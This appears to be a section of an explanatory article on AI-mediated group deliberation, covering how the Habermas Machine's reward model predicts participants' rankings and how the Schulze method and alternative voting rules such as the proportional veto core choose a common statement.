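The rule favours the word whose lowest probability across the participants' models is highest. Here that word is "be", which could lead to "be reviewed". For a whole text, the method adds up the log probabilities of the words under each participant's model and looks for the text whose lowest total is highest. In symbols, it maximises minᵢ Σₜ log πᵢ(aₜ | text so far), where πᵢ is participant i's model and aₜ is the word at step t.

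Choosing one word at a time can produce a text that never commits to anything, because vague words offend nobody. Blair and Larson therefore use two kinds of search that look further. *Finite lookahead* checks several words ahead before choosing the next one. *Beam search* develops a handful of the most promising partial texts at once and drops the rest.

They also prove a fairness guarantee for a lottery over statements, but not for a single statement. They choose the lottery that maximises the product of the participants' expected scores. With five participants, no two could reassign their two-fifths share of the probability to other texts and make one of them better off without making the other worse off. The guarantee covers only the texts that the method considers, and the base model proposes the words for those, so it still partly determines which texts are available. In the version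 that produces a single statement, a language model also polishes the finished text outside the search.

Blair and Larson's tests used questions and opinions from the Habermas Machine's data. Their main measure is *perplexity*, which is low when a participant's model predicts the text well, and they report it for the participant with the worst score. In a further test, another language model, GPT-4.1, ranked six statements on behalf of each participant, and the researchers recorded the worst rank each method received. Lower is better on both measures.

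| Method | Worst participant's perplexity (three questions) | Average worst rank out of six (five other questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 | 5.07 |
| Finite lookahead | 4.18 | 5.80 |
| Best of a few drafts (four, then five) | 6.35 | 5.33 |
| Habermas Machine procedure with an off-the-shelf model | 9.67 | 5.40 |
| Original Habermas Machine statement | 15.69 | Not tested |

The new methods do much better on perplexity. But they search for something very close to perplexity, and the models that guided the search also did the scoring. In the second set of tests, a different model also measured perplexity. Under that model, beam search scored 10.16, which is better than the Habermas Machine procedure (12.48) but worse than taking the best of five drafts (7.67). Blair and Larson also note that the original statement may look bad partly because a different model, Chinchilla, wrote it.

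Beam search and finite lookahead do less well in GPT-4.1's ranking, where beam search barely beats the Habermas Machine procedure and finite lookahead does worse. The best result, 3.33, came from writing 50 ordinary drafts and keeping the one with the best perplexity score.

No person rated any of these statements. This matters because a statement that uses the same words as someone's opinion can be easy to predict from that opinion and still contradict it. On the question of whether we live in a golden age of democracy, beam search had its usual low perplexity, averaging 3.22. But the example that Blair and Larson print opens by denying that we live in one, although two of the five participants had said that we do.

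Another way to reduce the model's control over the options is to let participants' representatives write them. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe a public platform where each user has an AI agent that learns their views, writes candidate statements and ranks everyone else's. The team includes Michiel Bakker, who worked on both DeepMind systems. The researchers compared ten ways of producing a statement across ten deliberations, with two language models judging on the agents' behalf. The platform's own method beat a simple one-model summary in 62% of one judge's clear verdicts and 93% of the other's. When a single model wrote 15 deliberately varied candidates and the agents only ranked them, the winning candidate beat the summary in 24% and 36%, respectively.

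That suggests authorship matters, but the comparison was unequal because the platform's statements had built up over weeks, while the alternatives came from a single round. Again, no human judged the results. The agents are also language models, and in one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions they wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase. Even if many agents share the drafting, the models behind them may still determine much of the range of candidate statements.

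### Whether a draft could make someone think again

A candidate statement could prompt reflection if it showed a reader a reason, or a way of looking at the question, that they had not considered. The generative model can produce such a statement, as in an example about speed limits that Bakker and colleagues print. One participant wanted lower limits to cut pollution and save fuel. The other two were mostly content with the current limits, and neither mentioned pollution. The system wrote that the limits were appropriate, that enforcement should be stricter near places such as schools, and that people needed more education about how fast driving affects fuel use and pollution.

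Two things in that statement might be new to a reader. The point about pollution came from another participant, and a good mediator would pass on such points. The proposal for more education was in none of the three opinions, so the model seems to have added it. Such an addition could be useful, but it could also be wrong, and nobody in the group can explain or defend it.

Tessler and colleagues mention an analysis of novelty in their supplementary materials but don't report its results in the article. Even a clear result would only partly show whether the statements prompt reflection. If a point is novel only when none of the opinions contained it, the education proposal is novel and the point about pollution isn't. But the point about pollution may have been the more thought-provoking one for the two participants who hadn't raised it, or they may have already known about it and left it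 out. To find out, researchers would have to ask people which reasons they had considered, then show them the statement and ask what they thought of any new ones.

The training does not reward the model for telling people something they hadn't thought of. Participants rated the quality of statements and how much they agreed with them, and a statement can do well on both by repeating what everyone already believes. The *Habermolt* comparison offers similar evidence, although its judges were language models. Low and colleagues found that statements which felt close to every agent tended towards generic language, while naming who should do what reduced support.

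The speed limit statement also shows how a compromise can weaken a participant's argument. The participant who raised pollution used it to argue for lower limits. The group statement presented pollution as a topic for public education, next to a sentence saying that the limits were fine. The other two participants therefore read about pollution, but not as a reason to change their minds.

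## How does the system predict what each participant will endorse?

After the generative model writes 16 drafts, the personalized reward model predicts how each participant would rank them, and the system uses these predictions to select a few for the group to read. This saves participants from reading some 2,000 words of rather similar text. The reward model's mistakes are hard to correct, because participants later rank only the drafts that were selected.

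### One model for every participant

The reward model is the 1.4-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla with a layer added by Tessler and colleagues. This layer outputs one number, the score, instead of next-token probabilities.

To score a draft for one participant, the system gives the model a text containing the question, that participant's opinion and the draft. After the critique round, it adds the participant's critique. The text never includes the other participants' opinions.

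*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) correctly describes a single reward model that evaluates the candidates using each participant's opinion. The word "personalized" has caused some confusion about this, and *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the procedure in a way that suggests a separately trained reward model for each participant. DeepMind could not have trained a separate model for each person, because before the first simulated election a participant has written one paragraph and has not ranked any candidates.

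The system uses the same model for every participant, and only the text the model receives changes. Two people who write the same paragraph get the same predicted ranking, even if they care about different things. The *Science* article lists only the opinion and the critique as information about the participant, so how someone ranked statements on the first question doesn't help the system predict their rankings on the next.

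Other designs do learn from a person's choices. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) treats a person's preferences as a weighted sum of general features that the model learns from many people. Person i's score for a text x is rᵢ(x) = Σₖ wᵢₖ φₖ(x), where φₖ(x) measures feature k and wᵢₖ is how much the person cares about it. To adapt to someone new, the system only has to estimate their weights. In experiments with language models, this method either clearly beat the alternatives or matched them while using a simpler design, depending on how much people in the training data disagreed. The alternatives included models that received information about the person in the prompt, which is roughly what the Habermas Machine does.

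### From rankings to scores

The team trained the reward model on rankings from earlier sessions. According to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the discussion forum LessWrong that draws on the supplementary materials, participants ranked four statements at a time. A ranking doesn't include scores, so the team first broke each one into pairs. The ranking C, A, D, B, for example, gives six comparisons: C beats A, D and B; A beats D and B; and D beats B.

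The Bradley-Terry model connects comparisons like these to scores. It gives each option a positive strength, s, and says that the chance of a person preferring A to B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A preferred to B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

The reward model can produce negative numbers, so its score r can't serve as a strength directly. Setting s = exp(r) solves this, because an exponential is always positive. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A) then gives:

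P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the model gives statement A a score of 1.2 and statement B a score of 0.2 for the supporter of votes at 16. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that the probability she prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%.

During training, the participant's real preference is known, and the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that preference. If the supporter preferred A, the penalty is −ln(0.73), or about 0.31. If she preferred B, it is −ln(0.27), or about 1.31. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty over all the pairs, so it learns to predict which kinds of statement people will prefer from the kinds of opinion they write.

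Only the difference between two scores matters here, so scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would also give 73%. Tessler and colleagues describe the scores as proportional to how much a participant is expected to agree, but the model learns only from comparisons, which show which statement a person likes more. Someone who would reject all 16 drafts still gets a complete predicted ranking.

To produce that ranking, the system sorts the drafts by score. Here are some invented scores for two participants and four drafts.

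| Draft | Supporter's score | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|
| A: lower the age to 16 and teach more politics | 1.2 | −0.9 |
| B: keep it at 18 but teach more politics | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| C: try votes at 16 in local elections first | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| D: keep it at 18 and change nothing else | −1.2 | 0.8 |

The supporter's predicted ranking is A, C, B, D, and the opponent's is B, D, C, A. The voting rule receives only these orders, so it can't account for how probable each preference is. The chance that the supporter prefers A to C is only 57%, while the chance that they prefer B to D is 80%, but each counts as one place in the ranking. Tessler and colleagues suggested in 2026 that a system could use a range of possible preferences, and the probability of each, instead of a single best guess.

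### The extra training on quality

The reward model had a second task during training. Participants had also rated each statement's quality, and the team reduced these ratings to two classes, in effect high and low. The model had to predict the class as well as the preferences. The penalty for getting this wrong is called an auxiliary loss, because the developers add it to the main one:

total loss = preference loss + λ × quality loss

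The number λ sets how much the extra task counts. Developers often add a task like this so that a model learns more from the same data. A quality rating also provides information about a statement on its own, which a comparison can't do.

The concern that quality ratings may favour confident writers therefore applies to selection as well as drafting.

### How accurate are the predictions?

The *Science* article gives no accuracy figure in its main text and refers readers to the supplement for details of the reward model. For the 2022 predecessor, Bakker and colleagues measured how often their reward model gave the higher score to the statement a participant had preferred out of two. The model was more accurate than all six of the simple rules they compared it with. One rule always picked the longer statement, and the other five picked the statement whose wording was closer to the participant's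 opinion, each measuring closeness differently. A second round of training data improved the model's accuracy by only about 1%.

This shows that the model was doing more than rewarding length or repeating people's words, but not how much each participant's opinion contributed to its predictions. Almost everyone would consider some statements better than others, and a model could get many pairs right by spotting those. To measure the opinion's contribution, the researchers would have needed to compare their model with one trained the same way but without the participant's opinion.

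Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, use a method that could answer this. They train a model to predict people's ratings without information about the rater, train it again with some, and compare the errors on new data. The drop in error measures how useful the information was for prediction. Their team includes several of the Habermas Machine's developers, and one of their six datasets consists of about 3,100 ratings from 259 people in its experiments.

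Sorensen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. On the four largest datasets, a person's earlier ratings significantly improved predictions of their later ones. The improvement was similar on the Habermas Machine data, but less certain because the sample was small. Demographic information generally added little, except in a survey of American opinion, where political affiliation predicted a lot. They didn't test written opinions, so we still don't know how much the paragraph each participant writes helps the Habermas Machine's predictions. But their results suggest that the system loses useful information by ignoring the rankings a participant has already given.

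People's inconsistency also limits how well their ratings can be predicted. In the 2022 study, participants rated every statement twice in a single session. Bakker and colleagues measured each person's consistency with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They excluded anyone below 0.6, about a third of the participants, and kept 1,028 of the 1,524 in the training data. A live system still has to predict the preferences of people as inconsistent as those who were excluded.

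Many of those people were probably not paying attention, but someone who was torn, or who reconsidered between the two ratings, would look the same on this measure. Filtering out careless raters may therefore also remove some of the few people in the data who were reconsidering.

### What happens without the reward model

Researchers can find out what a component contributes by removing it and rerunning the system (an ablation). The 2022 study compared four versions of the system on questions that had initially divided the group.

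| Version | Statements less divisive than the original position statement | Rounds with a statement everyone at least somewhat agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned drafting, with selection by the reward model | 65.6% | 40.8% |
| Fine-tuned drafting only | 58.8% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary Chinchilla, given examples | 53.1% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary Chinchilla, given instructions only | 54.6% | 33.8% |

Using the reward model to select statements raised people's ratings less than fine-tuning did, but it did more for unanimity. The share of rounds in which everyone accepted a statement stayed at about a third until Bakker and colleagues added the reward model, when it rose from 31.9% to 40.8%. This is probably because only the reward model predicts how each person will rate each draft. The two confidence intervals overlap slightly, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger than nine points.

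Tessler and colleagues repeated this kind of test for the Habermas Machine in the three main task cohorts. They report in their 2026 paper that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to producing statements that groups endorsed highly. This fits the 2022 results on unanimity. But taking out the simulated election removes both the reward model and the voting rule, so the result doesn't show how much came from predicting individuals' preferences. A more revealing test would keep the vote but use rankings from a model that was never given anyone's opinion. If endorsement hardly fell, the simulated election would mostly be weeding out poor drafts.

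The LessWrong explainer describes one session from the supplement in which a group discussed compulsory voting and ranked statements from four versions of the system, with and without each component. The full system won the first vote. After the critiques, the version with fine-tuned drafting but no simulated election won. By then, all the statements differed from the previous winner only in small details. One session isn't enough to establish which version is better, but it does show that the reward model makes little difference when the drafts are nearly the same.

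### The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro

The team also tested whether Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model and a leading Google model in 2024, could predict people's rankings from instructions alone, without special training. According to the LessWrong explainer, the researchers gave Gemini the question and a person's opinion and had it rank the statements in two ways. They then compared the individual rankings and the results of simulated elections with people's actual choices. Gemini always did better than chance but significantly worse than the small reward model. The explainer is a second-hand source and isn't always reliable (it calls the human mediators untrained, although they had received training), but Tessler and colleagues report the same overall result.

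The researchers think the reward model predicted better than Gemini because it had learned from thousands of people's preferences on exactly this task, while Gemini hadn't. They expected a larger fine-tuned model to do better than either.

Developers have replaced Gemini 1.5 Pro with much more capable models since this 2024 result, and a comparison of instructions and training on one old model can't show which would work better now. Sorensen and colleagues fine-tuned a model more than six times the size of the original reward model, but they predicted ratings from different information and didn't compare the two. Blair and Larson and the *Habermolt* team used newer language models to rank statements on people's behalf, but had no human judgments to check them against.

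The original comparison would be fairly easy to repeat, because DeepMind has published the questions, opinions and rankings. Anyone repeating it would also need some new rankings, in case a newer model had been trained on the published ones.

### Errors that fall on some people more than others

An average accuracy figure can hide poor predictions for individual participants. If the model gets 75% of pairs right for four members of a group and 55% for the fifth, its average is 71%, even though its predictions for the fifth person are only slightly better than chance. Her predicted vote counts the same as everyone else's, but that doesn't help her much if it is for the wrong statement.

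Tessler and colleagues (2026) say that a fair reward model must be equally accurate for everyone, and they compare an inaccurate one to a confusing ballot paper. They cite research suggesting that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who naturally write in non-standard English or in another language. People who find it hard to put their views into words face a similar risk, even though everyone has the same time and word limits.

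The training data came from people on a UK crowdsourcing site. Tessler and colleagues found that these participants were reasonably representative of the population, except that too few were over 65. They also say that the system worked equally well with the demographically representative sample in the virtual citizens' assembly. That is reassuring about average performance, but it doesn't show that the predictions were equally good for each group within the sample. The researchers call for targeted tests. Such a test would report accuracy separately by age, education, first language, dialect and length of opinion.

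Even a fluent writer leaves a lot out of one short paragraph. The supporter of votes at 16 who writes that young people pay tax doesn't say whether she would accept a trial in local elections or would rather wait for a full change. The model has to predict her preference from what people who wrote similar things tended to prefer, so it is likely to be least accurate for people whose combination of views is unusual. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* points out that the Habermas Machine infers people's preferences over the statements, whereas other systems ask for them directly.

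Participants later rank some statements themselves, which catches some of the model's errors. If the model wrongly predicts that the supporter would hate a statement backing the trial, she can still rank it highly when she sees it. But she won't see it if her predicted ranking has already helped to eliminate it.

### Letting participants see and correct the predictions

Tessler and colleagues propose tools that would show participants the reward model's predictions of their views during a session, so that they could check and correct them. They also suggest that the system could ask participants clarifying questions when its predictions of their preferences are uncertain. Zaghouani finds a similar demand among the system's critics.

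Sixteen drafts make 120 pairs for each participant, which is too many to check, but the Bradley-Terry probabilities show which pairs are worth asking about. In the earlier example, the system could ask the supporter whether she prefers A or C, because its estimate for that pair is close to 50%, and leave out B and D.

A corrected ranking shows that the system mispredicted a participant's preferences, but not why. Sorensen and colleagues' value profiles might help. These are short, plain-language descriptions of what a person seems to care about. One language model writes the profile from the person's past ratings, and another uses it to predict new ones. On the four large datasets, the profiles kept more than 70% of the useful information in those ratings. A participant might find it easier to correct a sentence such as "puts fairness to taxpayers first" than a list of scores.

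Corrections should improve aggregation, because the simulated election would then run on rankings closer to people's real ones. They might also prompt some reflection, if choosing between two drafts makes a person work out why one is better. But showing people a prediction of their own opinion could also influence them. Someone with no firm view might decide that the predicted ranking seems about right and adopt it. Researchers could check for this by having one group of participants rank a few statements before seeing the prediction and a second group rank them afterwards. If the second group's rankings were much closer to the prediction, the tool would be shaping people's views as well as recording them.

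### Agreement now, or agreement on reflection?

The reward model learned to predict the rankings people gave a few minutes after writing their opinions. If it did this perfectly, the result would be the same as asking all five participants to rank all 16 drafts immediately. That would be excellent aggregation, but it would not improve anyone's view on the voting age. Making the model more accurate only brings the system closer to reproducing the preferences people have at that moment, including any that rest on a mistake.

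Participants rank statements after reading them, so the rankings include their reactions to the arguments in those statements. The model may therefore learn which arguments tend to persuade people who write a certain kind of opinion. But a ranking based on a good reason and one based on flattering wording both appear in the data as a preference for A over B, so the model learns equally well from either. Using its predictions to select statements could favour texts that change minds, whether or not the reasons are good.

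The developers could instead train the model on rankings collected after participants had read a balanced briefing, questioned an expert or had a week to think. The mathematics would stay the same. The model would still receive the paragraph that a person wrote at the beginning, but it would predict how that person would rank the statements after considering the matter properly.

Training the model on people's later judgments could change which statement wins. Suppose people who oppose votes at 16 because they think teenagers know too little tend to warm to a local trial after reading about how trials work. The present model would predict that they rank the trial low, whereas a model trained on later judgments would predict a higher ranking. The group might then see a statement that none of them would have chosen at first.

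A small experiment suggests that reflective dialogue may help a model predict people's judgments. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), nine people had a dialogue designed to help them reflect, which averaged about 18 minutes, and also judged 50 cases based on the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about self-driving cars. Reward models built with the dialogue predicted their judgments with 65% accuracy, against 53% for a baseline (p = .05). With only nine participants, the true gain could be anywhere from 4 to 27 percentage points. The dialogue may have raised accuracy by helping people form steadier views, or just by giving the model more information about them.

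A more basic problem with the proposal is that predicting what people would think on reflection does not get them to reflect. The opponent of votes at 16 has not read the briefing. If the system ranks the trial highly on her behalf, it replaces her actual view with one she may never hold, and she has good reason to object. Using the prediction to choose which statements to show her would be easier to defend, as long as she could still reject them.

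The new model would also need much more validation than the existing one. The same people would have to rank the same statements before and after the briefing, and a control group would have to rank them twice over the same interval without a briefing. Otherwise, ordinary inconsistency could be mistaken for reconsideration. In 2022, a third of participants were excluded because their rankings were inconsistent. The new model would then have to predict the later rankings of people outside its training data better than the existing model does.

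Researchers would also have to apply the improvement test, since a later judgment isn't necessarily better. They would need to check the briefing too. If two fair briefings by different writers led people to very different rankings, the model would have learned to predict the effect of a particular briefing, and whoever wrote it would influence every statement the system chose.

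## How is the winning statement chosen?

The system chooses the winner by voting twice, first with the reward model's predicted rankings and then with participants' own.

### Two elections

The two elections use the same voting rule but differ in almost every other way. According to *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026), a critique of how the system votes, the real election has four statements.

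| | Simulated election | Real election |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 16 drafts | Four statements |
| Rankings | The reward model's predictions | Participants' own |
| Who has read the candidates | Nobody | The whole group |
| What the winner becomes | One of the four statements on screen | The statement the group critiques or, after the critiques, the winning revised statement |

If the full system produces all four statements, it writes 64 drafts to get them and another 64 after the critiques. A single question about the voting age can therefore involve eight simulated elections and two real ones.

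The four finalists may be as alike as the drafts they came from, so near-copies are a problem for both elections.

Because the vote uses only rankings, one of the four statements would still win if all five people disagreed with all of them.

### The Schulze method, step by step

The Schulze method is named after Markus Schulze, who devised it. It works in four steps.

1. **Compare every pair.** For each pair of statements, count how many voters rank one above the other. The statement with more voters on its side wins that contest.
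2. **Draw the wins as arrows.** Each arrow runs from winner to loser, and its strength is the number of voters on the winning side.
3. **Find the strongest paths.** A path is a chain of arrows from one statement to another, and it is only as strong as its weakest arrow. Where several paths connect X to Y, the strongest one counts.
4. **Compare the paths.** X beats Y if the strongest path from X to Y is stronger than the strongest path back. The winner is the statement that no other statement beats.

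If d(X, Y) is the strength of the arrow from X to Y, then the strongest path from X to Y has strength p(X, Y) = max over paths of (min over arrows in the path of d). Statement X beats statement Y when p(X, Y) > p(Y, X).

The last two steps often make no difference. If one statement wins all its contests, no arrow points to it, so no path leads to it and no other statement can beat it. Voting theorists call such a statement a Condorcet winner, and the Schulze method always elects it.

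### Near-copies

Tessler and colleagues say they chose the Schulze method because it protects against vote-splitting. Suppose the drafts include three versions of "keep the voting age at 18 but teach more politics" (A1, A2 and A3) and one statement in favour of votes at 16 (B). Three participants oppose lowering the age and two support it.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Opponent 1 | A1, A2, A3, B |
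| Opponent 2 | A2, A3, A1, B |
| Opponent 3 | A3, A1, A2, B |
| Supporters 1 and 2 | B, A1, A2, A3 |

If only first choices counted, B would win with two votes. The three opponents, though a majority, would lose only because the model had written several versions of the same idea and each opponent chose a different one.

The Schulze method elects A1, which wins all its contests: 4–1 against A2, 3–2 against A3 and 3–2 against B. The supporters can't get B elected, but their preference for A1 over A3 decides which version of the majority's idea wins.

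This property is called independence of clones. Statements are clones if no voter ranks any other statement between them. Adding another clone to a set can change which member of the set wins, but not whether a statement outside the set wins.

### Cycles and ties

Sometimes no statement wins all its contests. Suppose five voters rank statements A, B and C from best to worst. Two rank them A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. A beats B 3–2, B beats C 4–1, and C beats A 3–2, so the contests form a cycle.

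The strongest path from B to C is the direct arrow, with strength 4. The strongest path from C to B runs through A and has strength 3, so B beats C. The direct arrow from A to B has strength 3. The path from B to A runs through C, and its weakest arrow also has strength 3, so A and B tie. A and C also tie, which leaves A and B as joint winners.

Arora, Eppstein and Huynh state in *Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* that the Schulze method always produces a single winner when every contest has a different margin. With 16 drafts and five voters, the margins can't all be different, because there are 120 contests and only three possible results (5–0, 4–1 and 3–2). A draft that wins all its contests still wins outright, but if there is a cycle at the top, a tie is quite likely.

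Tessler and colleagues don't give a tie-breaking rule in their main text. The Schulze method allows several, and Schulze (2018) devotes a chapter of *The Schulze Method of Voting* to tie-breaking. His procedure draws ballots at random and uses their rankings, as The Liquid Democracy Journal explains. LiquidFeedback, a program for online decision-making, instead uses the order in which people submitted their proposals, because voters can't verify a computer's random draw.

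The choice can decide the result. If a system drew one of the five ballots and followed its order for A and B, A would win three times out of five. If it favoured the draft the model wrote first, the winner would depend on something unrelated to anyone's opinion.

The same cycle also shows a limit of independence of clones. Suppose C is a near-copy of A. Without C, A beats B by 3–2, but with C, A only ties with B. The guarantee doesn't apply because two of the five voters rank B between A and C. Chooi and colleagues call the property brittle because it holds only when every voter treats the copies alike. Two drafts that differ by one sentence will often fail that condition, since one participant may care a great deal about the sentence.

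### What the 2022 system did instead

The Habermas Machine's predecessor did not hold elections. Bakker and colleagues treated the reward model's scores as amounts of agreement and combined them with a social welfare function, a formula that turns individual amounts into one total for the group. They used a family of formulas with one adjustable parameter, α:

W_α(u₁, …, uₙ) = [(1/n) Σᵢ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α)), for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1

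Here uᵢ is participant i's predicted agreement. At α = 1 the formula becomes the geometric mean, (u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ)^(1/n). A higher α gives more weight to the people who like the draft least. In an invented example, draft X has predicted scores of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2, while draft Y has 5 from everyone.

| α | Draft X | Draft Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (utilitarian: the average) | 6.00 | 5.00 | X |
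| 1 (Bernoulli-Nash: the geometric mean) | 5.45 | 5.00 | X |
| 2 | 4.67 | 5.00 | Y |
| ∞ (Rawlsian: the lowest score) | 2.00 | 5.00 | Y |

This design is attractive because an organiser can decide openly how much to protect the least satisfied person. Bakker and colleagues tested whether this choice made any difference to real participants. They selected statements with the utilitarian, Bernoulli-Nash and Rawlsian formulas, had groups rate them, and calculated each group's welfare from the ratings under all three formulas.

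None of the formulas did best by its own standard. In the only statistically significant comparison, the utilitarian statements pleased the least satisfied member more than the Rawlsian ones did, even though the Rawlsian formula was meant to favor that member. Bakker and colleagues think part of the reason is that choosing for the average had already raised the lowest ratings, which left the other formulas little to add. The drafts may also have been so similar that the choice between them hardly mattered.

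Nobody has shown that the later change to voting made much difference either. The ablations did not compare the Schulze method with other rules. Researchers could use the published rankings to check how often another rule would have picked a different winner from the same four statements.

There are still two good arguments for using rankings, although Tessler and colleagues don't make them in the article.

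One problem is that adding up scores requires comparing how strongly different people feel, which Bakker and colleagues acknowledged assuming was possible "for simplicity". A score of 6 from one person may express the same enthusiasm as a 4 from another. The reward model makes this worse, because it was trained only on which of two statements a person rated higher. Bakker and colleagues discarded pairs of ratings that were a point or less apart, and didn't train the model on the size of the remaining gaps. A big difference between two of the model's scores therefore reflects its confidence about the order rather than how much the participant cares. Averaging those scores gives extra weight to people whose preferences are easy to predict.

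The other argument for rankings is that participants gain nothing by exaggerating how strongly they prefer one statement to another. Suppose participants scored the statements themselves and the highest average won. Someone whose honest scores for two statements are 6 and 4 could report 7 and 1. In a group of five, this would increase the first statement's lead by 0.8 points. In a ranking, both pairs of scores count as one preference for the first statement. Interaktive Demokratie's *How Aggregation Functions in Mass Deliberation Systems Can Incentivize Extremes* (2025) raises a related concern about online platforms that combine people's input to decide which contributions everyone sees.

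However, rankings don't distinguish a mild preference from a deep objection, and someone looking for common ground most needs to know about deep objections.

### What a minority can count on

Tessler and colleagues call the simulated election fair because every participant's vote has equal weight. Chooi and colleagues reply that the Schulze method is majoritarian, meaning it will satisfy a slim majority at a minority's expense. Tessler and colleagues report in *Science* that minority opinions did influence the statements, but that result is an average over many groups, and Chooi and colleagues want a guarantee that holds in every group.

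Here is a case where equal weight gives a minority nothing.

| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three opponents | Change nothing | Keep 18, teach more politics | Trial in local elections | Votes at 16 |
| Two supporters | Votes at 16 | Trial in local elections | Keep 18, teach more politics | Change nothing |

"Change nothing" wins every contest by 3–2, so the Schulze method elects it. This is a legitimate majority decision, but calling it common ground would be odd, because two of the five people like it least and the other three find their second choice acceptable.

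Chooi and colleagues propose the *proportional veto core*, a standard that the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives each coalition of voters the power to block statements in proportion to its size. A coalition with a share t of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer the same set of other statements to it, and that set makes up more than a share 1 − t of all available statements. The core is the set of statements that no coalition can block.

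In the example, the two supporters are 40% of the group, so they can block a statement if they both prefer more than 60% of the statements to it. Both prefer the other three statements, or 75%, to "change nothing", so they can block it. The three opponents need to prefer only more than 40% of the statements, so they can block both "votes at 16" and the local trial. Only "keep 18, teach more politics" remains.

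Whether one participant can block a statement depends on the number of candidates. In a group of five, she must prefer more than 80% of the candidates to that statement. With 16 drafts, any participant can block her bottom three. With four, the threshold is out of reach, because the other three statements make up only 75% of the candidates. So even if the real election had to respect the core, a lone dissenter could not block the statement she liked least.

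Four or 16 statements are also only a small sample of what the language model could have written. Chooi and colleagues therefore define the core over everything the model might produce, weighting each statement by its probability. They add some slack, ε, so that a coalition T blocks a statement only if it prefers a set S with

probability of S > 1 − |T|/n + ε

where n is the number of voters. The smallest ε at which nobody can block a statement is its *critical ε*. The closer this is to zero, the better the statement does as common ground.

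Weighting statements by how likely the model is to write them changes how the system treats repetition. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, independence of clones ensures that the insult wins, because the 99 neutral statements count as one option. Under the veto standard, the minority can block the insult because they prefer the other 99% of what the model writes.

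Their procedure for finding a suitable statement starts by drawing a large number of statements from the model. It then picks a voter at random and removes the statement that this voter likes least, repeating this with newly picked voters until one statement is left.

It needs a lot of statements to be reliable. With only the four in the example, there is a 22% chance that all three removals go to opponents, which would leave "change nothing". To land in the core with slack ε and a failure probability of at most δ, Chooi and colleagues' proof uses

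(8/ε²) × ln[(32/ε²δ) × ln(32/ε²δ)]

statements. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 10,800. The number doesn't grow with the population, which is useful for a national consultation, but it is absurd for five people with an hour to spare. Another of their results is that only 30 statements would have a 95% chance of including a suitable one at that level of slack. The difficulty is recognising it. A reward model could do the removing on participants' behalf, though the guarantee would then apply to its predictions rather than to their actual views.

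Chooi and colleagues tested voting rules on 100 simulated voters with varied backgrounds. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI language model, wrote a statement for each voter and ranked all 100 statements as that voter. The researchers applied each rule to a random 20 voters and 20 statements, then measured the winner's critical ε against the full set. These are the averages for two of the six topics.

| Rule | Abortion | Healthcare |
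|---|---|---|
| A veto rule that always picks from the sample's core | 0.0008 | 0.0003 |
| Borda count (points for each place in a ranking) | 0.0075 | 0.0005 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0030 |
| Most first choices | 0.0865 | 0.0158 |
| A random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0082 |

The Schulze method does about ten times worse than the veto rule on both topics. It still does well in absolute terms, since a critical ε of 0.0108 means that a slack of about one percentage point is enough to stop any coalition from blocking the winner. The measure also favours the veto rule, which was designed to satisfy it. The rules came out in the same order on real preference data from a public data library, but those data were not rankings of group statements. No one has yet said whether they would prefer the veto rule's winner.

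The researchers also let a language model write a new statement instead of choosing one. This worked fairly well with the mixed population. With only conservative voters, the model's statement on abortion had an average critical ε of 0.23, worse than the 0.18 for a random statement, while the veto rule's critical ε stayed close to zero. Voting can correct for a model's errors about the group if the candidates include a better statement.

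The veto standard also depends on what the model drafts. If the model hardly ever writes anything sympathetic to votes at 16, the supporters may not find enough statements they prefer for their veto to be of much use. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters have to find the source of the statements broadly acceptable. They also suggest a compromise in which the veto standard removes the statements that some coalition would block, and an ordinary voting rule chooses from the rest. This would be easy to add to the Habermas Machine.

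### Can participants steer the result?

When people rank statements, they can't gain by exaggerating how strongly they prefer one, but they can still gain by lying about the order. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that people can gain by lying under every non-random voting rule in which at least three options can win, unless one person decides everything.

In the cycle described earlier, for example, the fifth voter's honest ranking is C, A, B, and the result is a tie between A and B. If she instead ranks them A, C, B, then A beats both of the others by 3–2 and wins outright. By pretending to like A best, she avoids any risk of getting B, her least favourite.

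To do this in the real election, she would need a good idea of how the others will vote, which would be hard to get because participants never see one another's rankings. It would be harder still in the simulated election, where nobody casts a vote. She could only change her paragraph and hope that the reward model then ranked 16 unseen drafts in an order that helped her.

Overstating an opinion is a cruder and probably more tempting tactic. A supporter who would be content with a local trial might write that nothing short of full votes at 16 is acceptable, hoping to pull the drafts in her direction. The vote can't prevent this, because the statements are drafted first. But the tactic could backfire, because the reward model would predict her ranking from the opinion she wrote. It might rank the local trial low on her behalf and help eliminate a statement she wanted.

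Private writing makes such tactics easier, because nobody can challenge a participant for exaggerating.

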